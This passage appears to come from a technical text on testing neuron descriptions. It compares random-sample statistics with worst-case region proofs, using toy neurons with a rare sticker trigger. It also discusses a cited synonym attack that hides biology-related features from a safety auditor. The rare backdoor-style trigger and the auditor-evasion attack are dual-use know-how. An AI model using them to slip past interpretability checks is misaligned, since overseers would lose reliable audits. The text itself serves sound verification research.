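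A rare trigger can make a neuron pass a statistical test and fail a worst-case one. Suppose that x₁ measures how much curly fur an image contains, from 0 to 1, and that x₂ is 1 if a certain sticker is visible and 0 otherwise. A neuron has the pre-activation

p = x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5

Without the sticker, it fires exactly when x₁ is above 0.5. With the sticker, p is at least 1.5, so it fires whatever the image contains.

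If one image in a million shows the sticker, a random sample of 50,000 images has a 95% chance of containing none. The neuron would then match the description "fires only when x₁ is above 0.5" on every image in the sample, and we could conclude with 95% confidence that the description fails on fewer than about one image in 16,700. That conclusion is correct for images drawn from the same distribution, but it doesn't hold if someone deliberately adds stickers, because that changes the distribution. A random sample would need about three million images to have a 95% chance of including at least one sticker.

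With x₁ between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the upper bound on p is 2. The neuron reaches this value at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, so that input is a real counterexample. This calculation is possible only because the example includes a formula for fur.

A worst-case test can also fail for reasons that hardly matter. Suppose a different neuron has the pre-activation

p = x₁ − 0.5 + max(0, 1 − 4·|x₂ − 0.5|)

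The last term is zero when the sticker is absent or fully visible, and 1 when x₂ is 0.5. If the sticker is always one or the other, the description is true of every image. But the box between 0 and 1 includes x₂ = 0.5, where the neuron fires even with no fur.

Ladner and Althoff's main example may be a case of this. They took a sentence asking how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and built a region from the activations of versions in which a word was replaced by a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone". They searched this region and found a point where all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight. They present this as a synonym attack that could deceive a safety auditor. But the search changed the activations directly, and they don't give a sentence that produces this point.

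A region can even contain no real input. In the earlier example with unit u, h₁ and h₂ are never on together when x₁ is between −1 and 0. In the box where both are between 0.6 and 1, the pre-activation of u, h₁ + h₂ − 1, is at least 0.2, which proves that u fires throughout the box. The proof is sound, but no input with x₁ between −1 and 0 reaches the box.

It is worth running real inputs through the network and counting how many land in a hidden region before interpreting a proof about that region. Cheng and colleagues' region passes this check if their detector makes no mistakes on the training data, as they require, because every training image of a strong right bend then lies in the region the proof covers.
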